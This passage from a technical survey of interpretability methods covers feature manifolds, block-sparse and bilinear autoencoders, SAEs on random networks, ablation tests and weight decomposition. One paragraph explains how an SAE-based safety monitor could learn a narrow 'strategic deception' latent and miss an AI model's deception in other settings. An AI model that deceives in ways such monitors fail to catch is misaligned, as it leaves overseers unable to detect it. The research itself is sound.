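In a test on the three best latents each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings grouped the latents correctly. So did a simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is. Similarity between the latents' directions did not group them correctly. Engels and colleagues found their circles using that similarity, so they may have missed other shapes, although a test on nine latents is weak evidence for this.

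Applied to a whole BatchTopK dictionary with no concepts chosen in advance, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The steering experiments covered only temperature, age, years, colours and days, so we don't know whether the model uses this last group.

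Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the groups. It also puts each latent in only one group, although a latent for the last digit "7" might help to describe years, ages and prices. And it can't show whether a group of latents tiles a curve or represents separate atoms. Seven latents that tile a weekday loop are never active together, and the same is true of seven unrelated atoms that exclude one another, so both sets give negative couplings.

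### What curves do to a growing dictionary

Tiling could also explain why large dictionaries still miss many rare concepts. When a dictionary grows, training can use an extra latent for a rare feature that has none yet, or to divide a common curve more finely. On a circle of radius 1, $n$ evenly spaced latents that rebuild every point exactly have an average total strength of

$$\frac{2\tan(\delta/2)}{\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{2\pi}{n}$$

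When an SAE exactly reconstructs points on a unit circle using evenly spaced, unit-length decoder directions, its activations sum on average to 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24, and the sum never falls below 1. Each extra latent therefore lowers the sparsity penalty a little. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

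They then worked out when this would use up a dictionary. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of $N$ latents finds a number of features proportional to

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so doubling the dictionary's size yields only about 62% more features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and all the others were on-off features. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the curve.

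Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, and some of their results suggest otherwise. When the points also varied in distance from the origin, as activations of varying strength do, the SAE stopped at about two latents per dimension. One likely reason is that a ReLU latent switches on at a fixed threshold. A latent that covers 30 degrees on each side of its direction at radius 1 covers 64 degrees at radius 2 and never switches on at radius 0.5, so it can't act as a narrow tile at every strength.

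If a dictionary tiled curves finely, many of its latents would point in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. Few did in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one the researchers examined closely, those neighbours were never active.

Their estimate of $\alpha$, 0.5 to 0.7, is less useful. They derive it from how quickly the activity of Gemma latents falls with rank, but the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, give a negative $\alpha$ under their own formula.

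### Units that are subspaces or surfaces

In a block-sparse featurizer, the unit is a small group of directions called a block. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, rebuild an activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ strengths, which can be negative. In two of their three versions, only the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$ are active. The sparsity limit therefore applies to blocks, and the strengths within an active block can vary freely. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows where on the shape the input lies. A block of two directions can hold a whole circle.

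On artificial sums of lines and curved shapes, the matching block explained 93% to 97% of a shape's variance on average, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE. The test favours blocks because the researchers made the data by adding shapes in small subspaces, the same structure a block-sparse featurizer assumes.

Fel and colleagues found that blocks also gave shorter total descriptions of real activations than single directions in DINOv3, a vision network, at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Part of the saving comes from using fewer bits to identify the active units. Listing which 10 of 1,000 three-direction blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while listing which 30 of 3,000 separate latents are active takes about 239.

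Fel and colleagues also applied blocks to the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, a vision network. Each neuron responds to curves at a narrow range of orientations, and SAE latents divide the orientations in the same way. A single block covered all 360 degrees. Fel and colleagues conclude that the split across many SAE latents is an artifact of the method. But the narrowly tuned neurons are part of the network, and each applies its own threshold before its output reaches the next layer. So these neurons are at least as good candidates for the network's units as the full circle, unless later layers turn out to use only the position on the circle that the neurons encode together.

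*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the method independently and got more mixed results. Each data point combined four features from a set of 64 lines and 64 curved shapes, and the featurizer used four blocks at a time, so the settings were nearly ideal. The best block for a feature explained 77% of its variance on average, compared with 36% for the best latent of an SAE of the same size. Grouping the SAE's latents afterwards raised its score to 60% or 65%, but the gain shrank when some features tended to occur together, while the blocks were unaffected.

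Some curved shapes still split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and which shapes split varied with the seed. The two blocks were nearly at right angles and described different directions of variation, so the split differed from tiling. Up to three straight features also sometimes merged into one block, because every block had three dimensions. With blocks of one, two and three dimensions, training still didn't match blocks to the right features, although the researchers calculated that a correct match would have had a lower loss. Making overlapping blocks compete for each input reduced splitting and raised the share of shapes recovered well from 77% to 90%.

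Another approach keeps one number per latent but changes what it responds to. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that add up squares:

$$z = \lambda_1 (v_1 \cdot x)^2 + \lambda_2 (v_2 \cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

With two perpendicular directions and equal positive weights, $z$ is proportional to the squared distance from the origin in their plane. It is constant around any circle centered at the origin, so a single latent can detect the whole circle. With one positive and one negative weight, the latent detects when one direction is present without the other. But squaring discards the overall sign, so $x$ and $-x$ give the same result.

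They trained these autoencoders on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. When they limited how many directions the latents could combine, five dimensions captured most of the typical latent. Without the limit, most latents used nearly every available dimension. They write that this structure "does not emerge unless explicitly required", so the low dimension of the shapes depends partly on the limit.

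Changing only the sparsity penalty also changed the units. Individual latents agreed by 15% to 50% between settings, while the overall space they described agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues suggest asking which decomposition is easiest to interpret instead of which is true. The team hasn't yet tested what happens in the network when one of these latents is deleted.

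### What the analyst still chooses

Larger units remove one arbitrary choice and turn several others into testable questions. They don't end the dispute, because an analyst still has to choose the coordinates within a unit and its number of dimensions, and decide where one manifold ends and another begins and whether manifolds add together.

Choosing coordinates within a block is as harmless as choosing the zero of longitude. We can convert a longitude measured from Greenwich into one measured from Paris by subtracting about 2.34 degrees, and no city moves. For a block, we can rotate the directions by any rotation $Q$ and adjust the strengths to match:

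$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^\top)(Q D_g)$$

Two SAEs trained on a circle could end up with different latents. Two sets of blocks that span the same plane differ only in the axes they use for it, and changing those axes doesn't affect the reconstruction or the length of $z_g$.

We could measure positions on the weekday loop by angle or by how much the model's answers change. Gupta and colleagues' steering results imply that the halfway point between Monday and Tuesday depends on which scale we use. We can identify a position with either scale, but we have to specify the scale when we claim that two pairs of points are equally far apart.

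The position of a manifold's zero can matter too. If two manifolds are always active together, shifting them by opposite amounts leaves their sum unchanged, as with the colours and shapes. But the shift changes the activation that remains when one manifold is deleted. The data could determine where the zeros belong if each manifold sometimes occurs without the other.

We can't choose the number of dimensions by reconstruction alone, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues instead choose the size that minimizes description length. A larger block leaves less error to describe but takes more numbers to specify, and in DINOv3 the total was shortest with two to four dimensions per block. Blocks allowed 16 dimensions used only about three on average. This is good evidence that the data constrain block size, but the result still depends on how much error we tolerate.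 Fel and colleagues based their tolerance on practical tasks. Image classification worked almost as well with about 20% of the variance lost, while depth estimation could tolerate a loss of only about 10%. A direct test would be to delete a block's smaller dimensions and check whether the network's output changes.

Boundaries between manifolds are harder to settle. Colours in Llama vary in both hue and lightness, which we could treat as one surface or as two separate properties. We can again use description length to choose. Suppose it takes 10 bits to name a unit and 5 bits to give a position along one dimension. When two properties occur together, describing them takes 30 bits with two separate units and 20 with one combined unit. When only one occurs, a separate unit takes 15 bits and the combined unit still takes 20. The combined unit therefore gives a shorter description on average if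 the properties occur together in more than a third of the cases where either is present. If we need only 3 bits per position, the threshold falls to 23%.

The data and the precision together determine where this rule draws the boundary, so it would also combine dogs with leashes if texts mention them together often enough, even if the network handles them separately. To find the network's own boundary, we would need to change one property and check whether later layers still respond to the other in the same way. This test might show that the decade and the last digit of a year are separate units, that they form one unit, or that some later layers combine them and others don't, in which case there would be no single boundary.

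The assumption that manifolds add is the most important of these choices, because blocks, like ordinary SAEs, depend on it. It makes a prediction that we can test. If "hot" and "Tuesday" are points on two manifolds that add, changing Tuesday to Wednesday should move the activation by the same amount on hot days as on cold ones:

$$x_{\text{hot, Tue}} - x_{\text{hot, Wed}} = x_{\text{cold, Tue}} - x_{\text{cold, Wed}}$$

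If this fails by more than the noise, the temperature and day manifolds don't simply add. An analyst could keep the assumption that manifolds add by introducing another manifold for combinations of temperature and day, but if they did this for every pair of concepts, the description would no longer be short.

Other methods assume that each activation is a blend of typical points, with weights that sum to one. Bhalla and colleagues show that such methods can't separate manifolds that add. A blend of "hot Tuesday" and "cold Thursday" mixes temperature and day together, so no group of typical points describes the day alone. In the artificial test by Fel and colleagues, a method of this kind explained only 38% of a shape's variance, and changing it to add its parts raised this to about 88%. Because the test data were built as sums, the result shows that the choice of assumption matters, but not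 which assumption fits a real network. Fel and colleagues expect blocks to be a poor match for language, where they think the structure may be hierarchical or change over time.

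## Whether the features belong to the trained network or to its data

A dictionary can be accurate, reproducible and easy to label without containing the units that the network computes with. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into about fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its last thirty use those numbers to draw. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the later layers do nothing special for giraffes, and they would draw a unicorn if we set the fifty numbers to suit one, even if the training data had no unicorns.

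### What the animal-drawing network shows

The SAE tends to learn whole animals for the same reason that a large one tends to learn combinations of colours and shapes. If a giraffe has strength 1 on each of the fifty numbers, and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is 50 with fifty separate latents and about 7.1 with a single "giraffe" latent. Variables such as size and furriness are useful to an algorithm because they combine freely, so most of them are active on every input, which an SAE's penalty discourages.

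The "giraffe" latent is therefore not a unit that the later layers use, but it would pass the usual test. If we replace it with the "elephant" latent, all fifty numbers change at once and the network draws an elephant, as we would expect from the label. To see the problem, we would have to change only the tail length, and a dictionary of whole animals has no latent for that.

It is less clear whether training produced the "giraffe" latent. In training, the first thirty layers learned which fifty numbers go with the word "giraffe", so the giraffe's position in the later layers comes from training. But that position gets its own latent only because the analyst's requests included giraffes. If the requests had all been for dogs, the dictionary would have latents for dog breeds instead.

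The animal-drawing example is less worrying for language models because they do many other things. The variables for one task matter only when that task comes up, so they are sparse across all text even if all fifty are active together. Dictionary size is also limited. Using 1,000 animal latents instead of 50 separate ones reduces the penalty by about 43 units on each drawing request. If one input in 10,000 is such a request, the average reduction is 0.0043 per input, and the 950 extra latents might reduce the penalty more on other inputs. This argument gets weaker as dictionaries grow.

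*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives a clearer example of a latent that comes from the data. Suppose a language model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and an analyst then fits an SAE to the model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably learn latents for Wikipedia's citation format or its neutral style, though nothing in the model's training would have led it to reserve a direction for either. Fitting the SAE to the model's own training text wouldn't fully solve this, because a topic can be common in that text without being one of the model's own units.

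The post also describes how this could mislead a safety monitor. An SAE trained while a model plays strategy games might learn a latent for "strategic deception", although the model relies on a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor based on that latent would catch deception in those games but could miss it elsewhere.

It proposes a test in which someone sees five real SAE latents and five invented directions with similar properties, and has to pick out the real ones without using the dataset. This would be easy in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, because the weights line up with the features. In a language model, one possible clue is how the network responds to small disturbances. Some theories of superposition predict that a network suppresses them in its own features, but it might not do so along invented directions.

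### Dictionaries of untrained networks

We can measure how much the data supplies by fitting dictionaries to networks that haven't learned anything. Bricken and colleagues did this with one small model, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did it with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

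- the trained model
- a model with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

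For each SAE, 100 latents were scored on how well an automatically written description predicted which tokens activated them. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$, where $D$ contains the directions and $z$ the strengths. If the layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

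$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The strengths are unchanged even though the directions differ, so an SAE can still find latents that activate on the same text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks create sparsity. After passing through a random two-layer network, unstructured noise was almost as easy to describe sparsely as structured data. They leave open which effect matters more.

SAEs may be unusually prone to finding meaningful features in random networks when the data is language. In chess, earlier researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in text, so sparsity and meaning go together, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare.

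The scores don't measure how simple the latents are, so a latent that activates only on the word "file" gets a high score because it is easy to describe. The researchers measured simplicity with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and about 2.1 if it spreads evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was mostly lower in the random models and didn't rise with depth, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In an informal version of the experiment on the smallest Pythia model, the most interesting latents of the fully random network also responded to single tokens. When the network kept its trained embeddings, some latents responded to groups such as "make", "makes" and "making".

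Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is, since the noise control also had high entropy. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that a high average labelling score shows what a network has learned, but little reason to doubt the abstract latents of later layers. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks.

A feature can also belong to both the data and the network. A language model learns regularities in its text by learning to predict the next token, so we should expect many of its features to match clusters that already exist in the text. To show that training produced a particular latent, we would have to look for a counterpart in the random versions of the network and find none. Comparing average scores doesn't test whether an individual latent has a counterpart.

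### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead, so their experiments test whether training the *dictionary* matters.

The first test used artificial data in 100 dimensions, made from 3,200 known directions with 20 active on average. The SAEs had the right size and sparsity for this data. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, a failure that checking only the reconstruction would have missed. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mostly the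 common ones.

For language models, where nobody knows the true directions, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with its encoder. The third could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

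They scored each SAE on two tasks besides reconstruction. In the classification task, a simple classifier used only the best latent, or the best five, to detect a concept such as sentiment or language. In the editing task, they replaced some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model would then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

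| SAE | Variance explained | Classification, one latent | Classification, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labelling scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

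Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 comparisons of classification and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

The editing scores should also be measured from 0.5 rather than 0. Each score is the average of how often the target fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same, and an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and about 1 on the second. Relative to 0.5, the trained SAE gained 0.22 and the SAE with fixed random directions gained only 0.05. In the other two layers, almost every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the task was of little use for distinguishing good dictionaries from bad ones.

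The baseline that did best is also less random than it seems. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach about 0.6 with any one feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Unrelated directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each latent could have learned a lot. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95 limits a latent's similarity with a feature to about 0.31. Classification with one latent then fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, both still fairly close to the trained scores. These results support the researchers' main point that such tests can't show that an SAE has found a network's features.

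The results mainly concern the view that the dictionary is the analyst's choice. A large set of mostly arbitrary directions gives readable latents and decent scores, probably because a threshold on almost any direction picks out some cluster of similar activations. But those clusters come from a trained network, so the latents can still carry information about what it learned. The baselines show that many dictionaries can reveal some of this information, but not that all dictionaries are equally good.

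### Switching latents off

Labelling and classification scores can't show that the network uses a latent, and even changing the latent supports only a limited conclusion. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation makes the model refuse more often, we can conclude that the activation influences refusal on the prompts we tried. This doesn't show that it is *the* mechanism for refusal, or that changing it will have the same effect on a new kind of prompt. Claims about what would have happened on one particular input if an activation had been different need even stronger evidence.

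They compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, in the animal-drawing network, "giraffe" and the fifty numbers seem equally good descriptions as long as we only swap whole animals, and the difference appears when we change one number. Steering along curves is another way to test positions that ordinary inputs don't reach. Researchers have done this with the days of the week.

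When we switch off a latent, we also have to choose a value to replace its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists zero, the average value and the value from a different input as common choices, and these can give different results. If a latent is always active at about the same strength, zero is a value that the later layers have never received, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the label. For comparison, we also need to measure how much the output changes when we switch off other, equally active latents.

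Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, made such a comparison. They trained SAEs at seven points during the training of two Pythia models and matched latents across these points by the tokens that activated them. In Pythia-160M, 51 latents kept a stable pattern through most of training. They removed all 51 at once, across several layers, and measured how much the loss rose. They repeated this with 49 latents that had an equally broad role but less stable histories, and with 52 narrower latents matched for layer and frequency.

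| Latents removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Stable through training | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Equally broad, less stable | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrower, equally frequent | −0.01 | 0.24 |

A rise of 0.90 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5. The uncertainty ranges for the two broad groups overlap a lot in the smaller model but are clearly separate in the larger one. Removing one latent at a time had shown no difference between broad and narrow latents, so the choice of test matters as much as the choice of baseline. Latents that reappear across seeds also had a greater effect in GPT-2, which is a second line of evidence that some latents matter much more to the network than others.

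Stecher and colleagues also show that a network can use a latent that training only partly created. About a third of the stable latents were already weakly active before the first training step, so they came initially from the random weights and the text. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 73% of the smaller model's stable latents were present, although the model still predicted text badly. But their directions took much longer to settle. When the researchers replaced each stable latent's final direction with the one from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the latents.

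So the text seems to strongly influence when these latents switch on, while training determines most of the direction that later layers read. Two details make this less certain. The researchers trained each SAE for only 4,000 steps, though they also ran a check with a larger budget. And the most important stable latents tracked boundaries between bytes rather than recognizable concepts.

Successfully steering a model by turning up an SAE latent is weak evidence that the latent is special, because another direction might work better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when people have labelled examples of a concept, methods that use the labels often beat SAEs both at detecting the concept and at steering the model towards it. This isn't a fair test of whether SAE latents are the network's units, because the labels give the other methods information about which concept to find.

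### The activity that SAEs leave out

Tests on latents ignore whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The fully trained SAE on Gemma explained 85% of the variance, leaving 15% unexplained. Variance averages squared distances, so the typical error is the square root of 0.15, or a little under 40%, of the activation's typical distance from the average activation.

The usual measures make this error look small. One common score is the rise in loss from replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, divided by the rise from replacing it with zeros. If the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.4 and zeros raise it by 8, the score is 5%, yet a rise of 0.4 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a third. Stecher and colleagues' measurements also leave out this loss, because their baseline was a model already running on reconstructions.

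Which units the SAE error belongs to matters more if the error isn't just noise. According to *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, experiments by Gurnee in 2024 suggest that SAE errors have an abnormal effect on a model's output, so we can't assume that the network ignores them. The errors could include curved structures, rare features or computation that no sparse list of parts describes well.

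Some researchers expect better methods to explain most of the error, and see the present gap as a sign that the field is young. Others suspect that the network itself is partly messy, because explanations of a model's behaviour tend to lose their sparsity when they have to account for nearly all of its performance.

### Maps that can match anything

To test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, we say which part of the activation stores each of the algorithm's variables, change those parts, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network ran the algorithm. This test can't tell us which units are the network's own unless we limit how activations may correspond to variables.

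Suppose a network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for this stores $a$ and $b$ and checks whether they differ. Another computes "both" and "at least one", and outputs 1 if "at least one" is true and "both" is false. If the activation is different for each of the four inputs, we can write a table for either algorithm that translates activations into values of its variables and back.

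To test the second algorithm, we take the input (0, 0) and change "at least one" from false to true. The table translates the new values into the activation for (1, 0), and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. No input makes "both" true and "at least one" false, but the table can give that case any spare activation that leads to an output of 0. The first algorithm passes in the same way. The two algorithms pass every test, whatever the network does, because the table can match their values to whichever activations produce the predicted outputs.

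Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They also reported perfect matches between an algorithm and language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task.

The test becomes informative again if we restrict the translation, for example to weighted sums. Suppose the activation is the pair $(a, b)$. Weighted sums can then recover $a$ and $b$ but not "both", because any weighted sum that gives 0 for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) also gives 0 for (1, 1). If another network stores "both" and "at least one" instead, the second algorithm passes, and the first fails because (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same activation. So the restricted test can distinguish two networks that behave identically.

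The analyst has to choose how to restrict the translation, but some choices are better justified than others. Weighted sums are a natural limit because the next layer begins by computing them. A test that allowed only single directions would be too strict, because it would miss the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A practical safeguard is to repeat the test on a network with random weights. If the test still finds the algorithm there, the translation is too powerful.

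### Splitting the weights

One way to depend less on the analyst's data is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations, since the weights are the same whatever text we feed in. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to write the weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced later that year, uses pieces of the form $uv^\top$. Each piece takes the activation's component along one direction, $v$, and produces an output along another, $u$. The method also tests the pieces that supposedly don't matter for an input by removing random amounts of them and checking that the network's output stays the same.

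This rules out the giraffe. Take a weight matrix $W$ in the drawing layers, and suppose that 1,000 animals have activations spread evenly over the fifty dimensions. We could try to give each animal its own piece, which reads along the animal's direction $h_i$ (of length 1) and writes whatever $W$ writes for it. Each piece works perfectly for its own animal. But together they add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} W h_i h_i^\top = \tfrac{1000}{50}\,W = 20W$$

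because 1,000 directions cover fifty dimensions twenty times over. We could add more pieces to cancel the excess, but the network's output would then change when we removed random amounts of them. In this example, a dictionary of activations can have one latent per animal, while a decomposition of the weights can't have one piece per animal.

It is harder to show that the decomposition would find size and furriness. A matrix can have many exact decompositions. For example, the matrix that copies two numbers unchanged is a sum of two pieces in more than one way:

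$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first number is active only on French text and the second only on code, the first decomposition needs one piece per input and the second needs two, so sparsity selects the first. This result depends on the inputs, which an analyst chose. In the drawing network, all fifty numbers are active on every request, so every rotation of the fifty pieces is equally sparse. Picking out furriness would require something other than sparsity, such as a neuron in a later layer that responds only to furriness.

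Decomposing weights therefore leaves the analyst less choice, because the pieces have to add up to the real network, which is a much stronger condition than reconstructing its activations. But the analyst still decides what counts as a simple piece, how to balance simplicity against the number of pieces in use, and which inputs to run. A curved structure may cause the same trouble as in an SAE, because a single $uv^\top$ piece reads along only one direction.

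*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related method, the sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), whose units are also operations. It replaces a block of the network with learned matrices, a few of which are active at a time. In a network that adds numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, one such matrix can be a rotation that performs the addition. The rotation is a natural unit for the task, and separate latents for each hour would hide it. But the matrices only have to reproduce the block's output, not add up to its weights, so they could compute that output differently from the network.

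### Building the units into the network

Another way around the problem is to train a network to use units that the analyst can read. If later layers can receive information only through those units, the network has to use them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an early attempt, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes the neurons in a layer compete. It multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax, a formula that gives most of the weight to the largest number. With inputs of 4, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. With SoLU, more neurons each responded to a single concept. But the network also used these analyst-chosen units in a different way, packing other features into the small outputs, which a later rescaling step could make large again.

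Weight-sparse training restricts the connections instead. After each training step, Gao and colleagues (2026), whose work the survey describes, set all but the largest weights to zero, eventually leaving fewer than 1% in the sparsest models. Each neuron then received input from far fewer others, and the circuits for particular tasks became much smaller. Removing parts of the network confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for the tasks. Sparser models performed worse, although larger ones lost less. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains hard, and training them takes much more computing power than usual.

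An analyst could go further and fix a dictionary in advance, requiring every activation to be a sum of a few of its directions. The dictionary would then describe every activation exactly, which would end the dispute about reconstruction, and later layers could use nothing else.

But it wouldn't guarantee that each direction means something. With 1,000 directions and two active at a time, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the network could give each pair its own meaning. In the country codes "FR" for France and "FI" for Finland, for example, "F" means nothing by itself. Bricken and colleagues' small calculation gives a reason to expect this, since a neuron that responded to two contexts gave a lower loss than one that responded to only one. The directions would then be the network's own, but their labels could still be wrong.

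These methods also explain a different network from the one we started with. A weight-sparse model may solve a task with a simple circuit while an ordinary model solves it in some other way. Fine-tuning comes closer to explaining an existing model. Researchers have fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with little loss in performance. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, but we would still have to check that the extra training simplified the original computation rather than replacing it.
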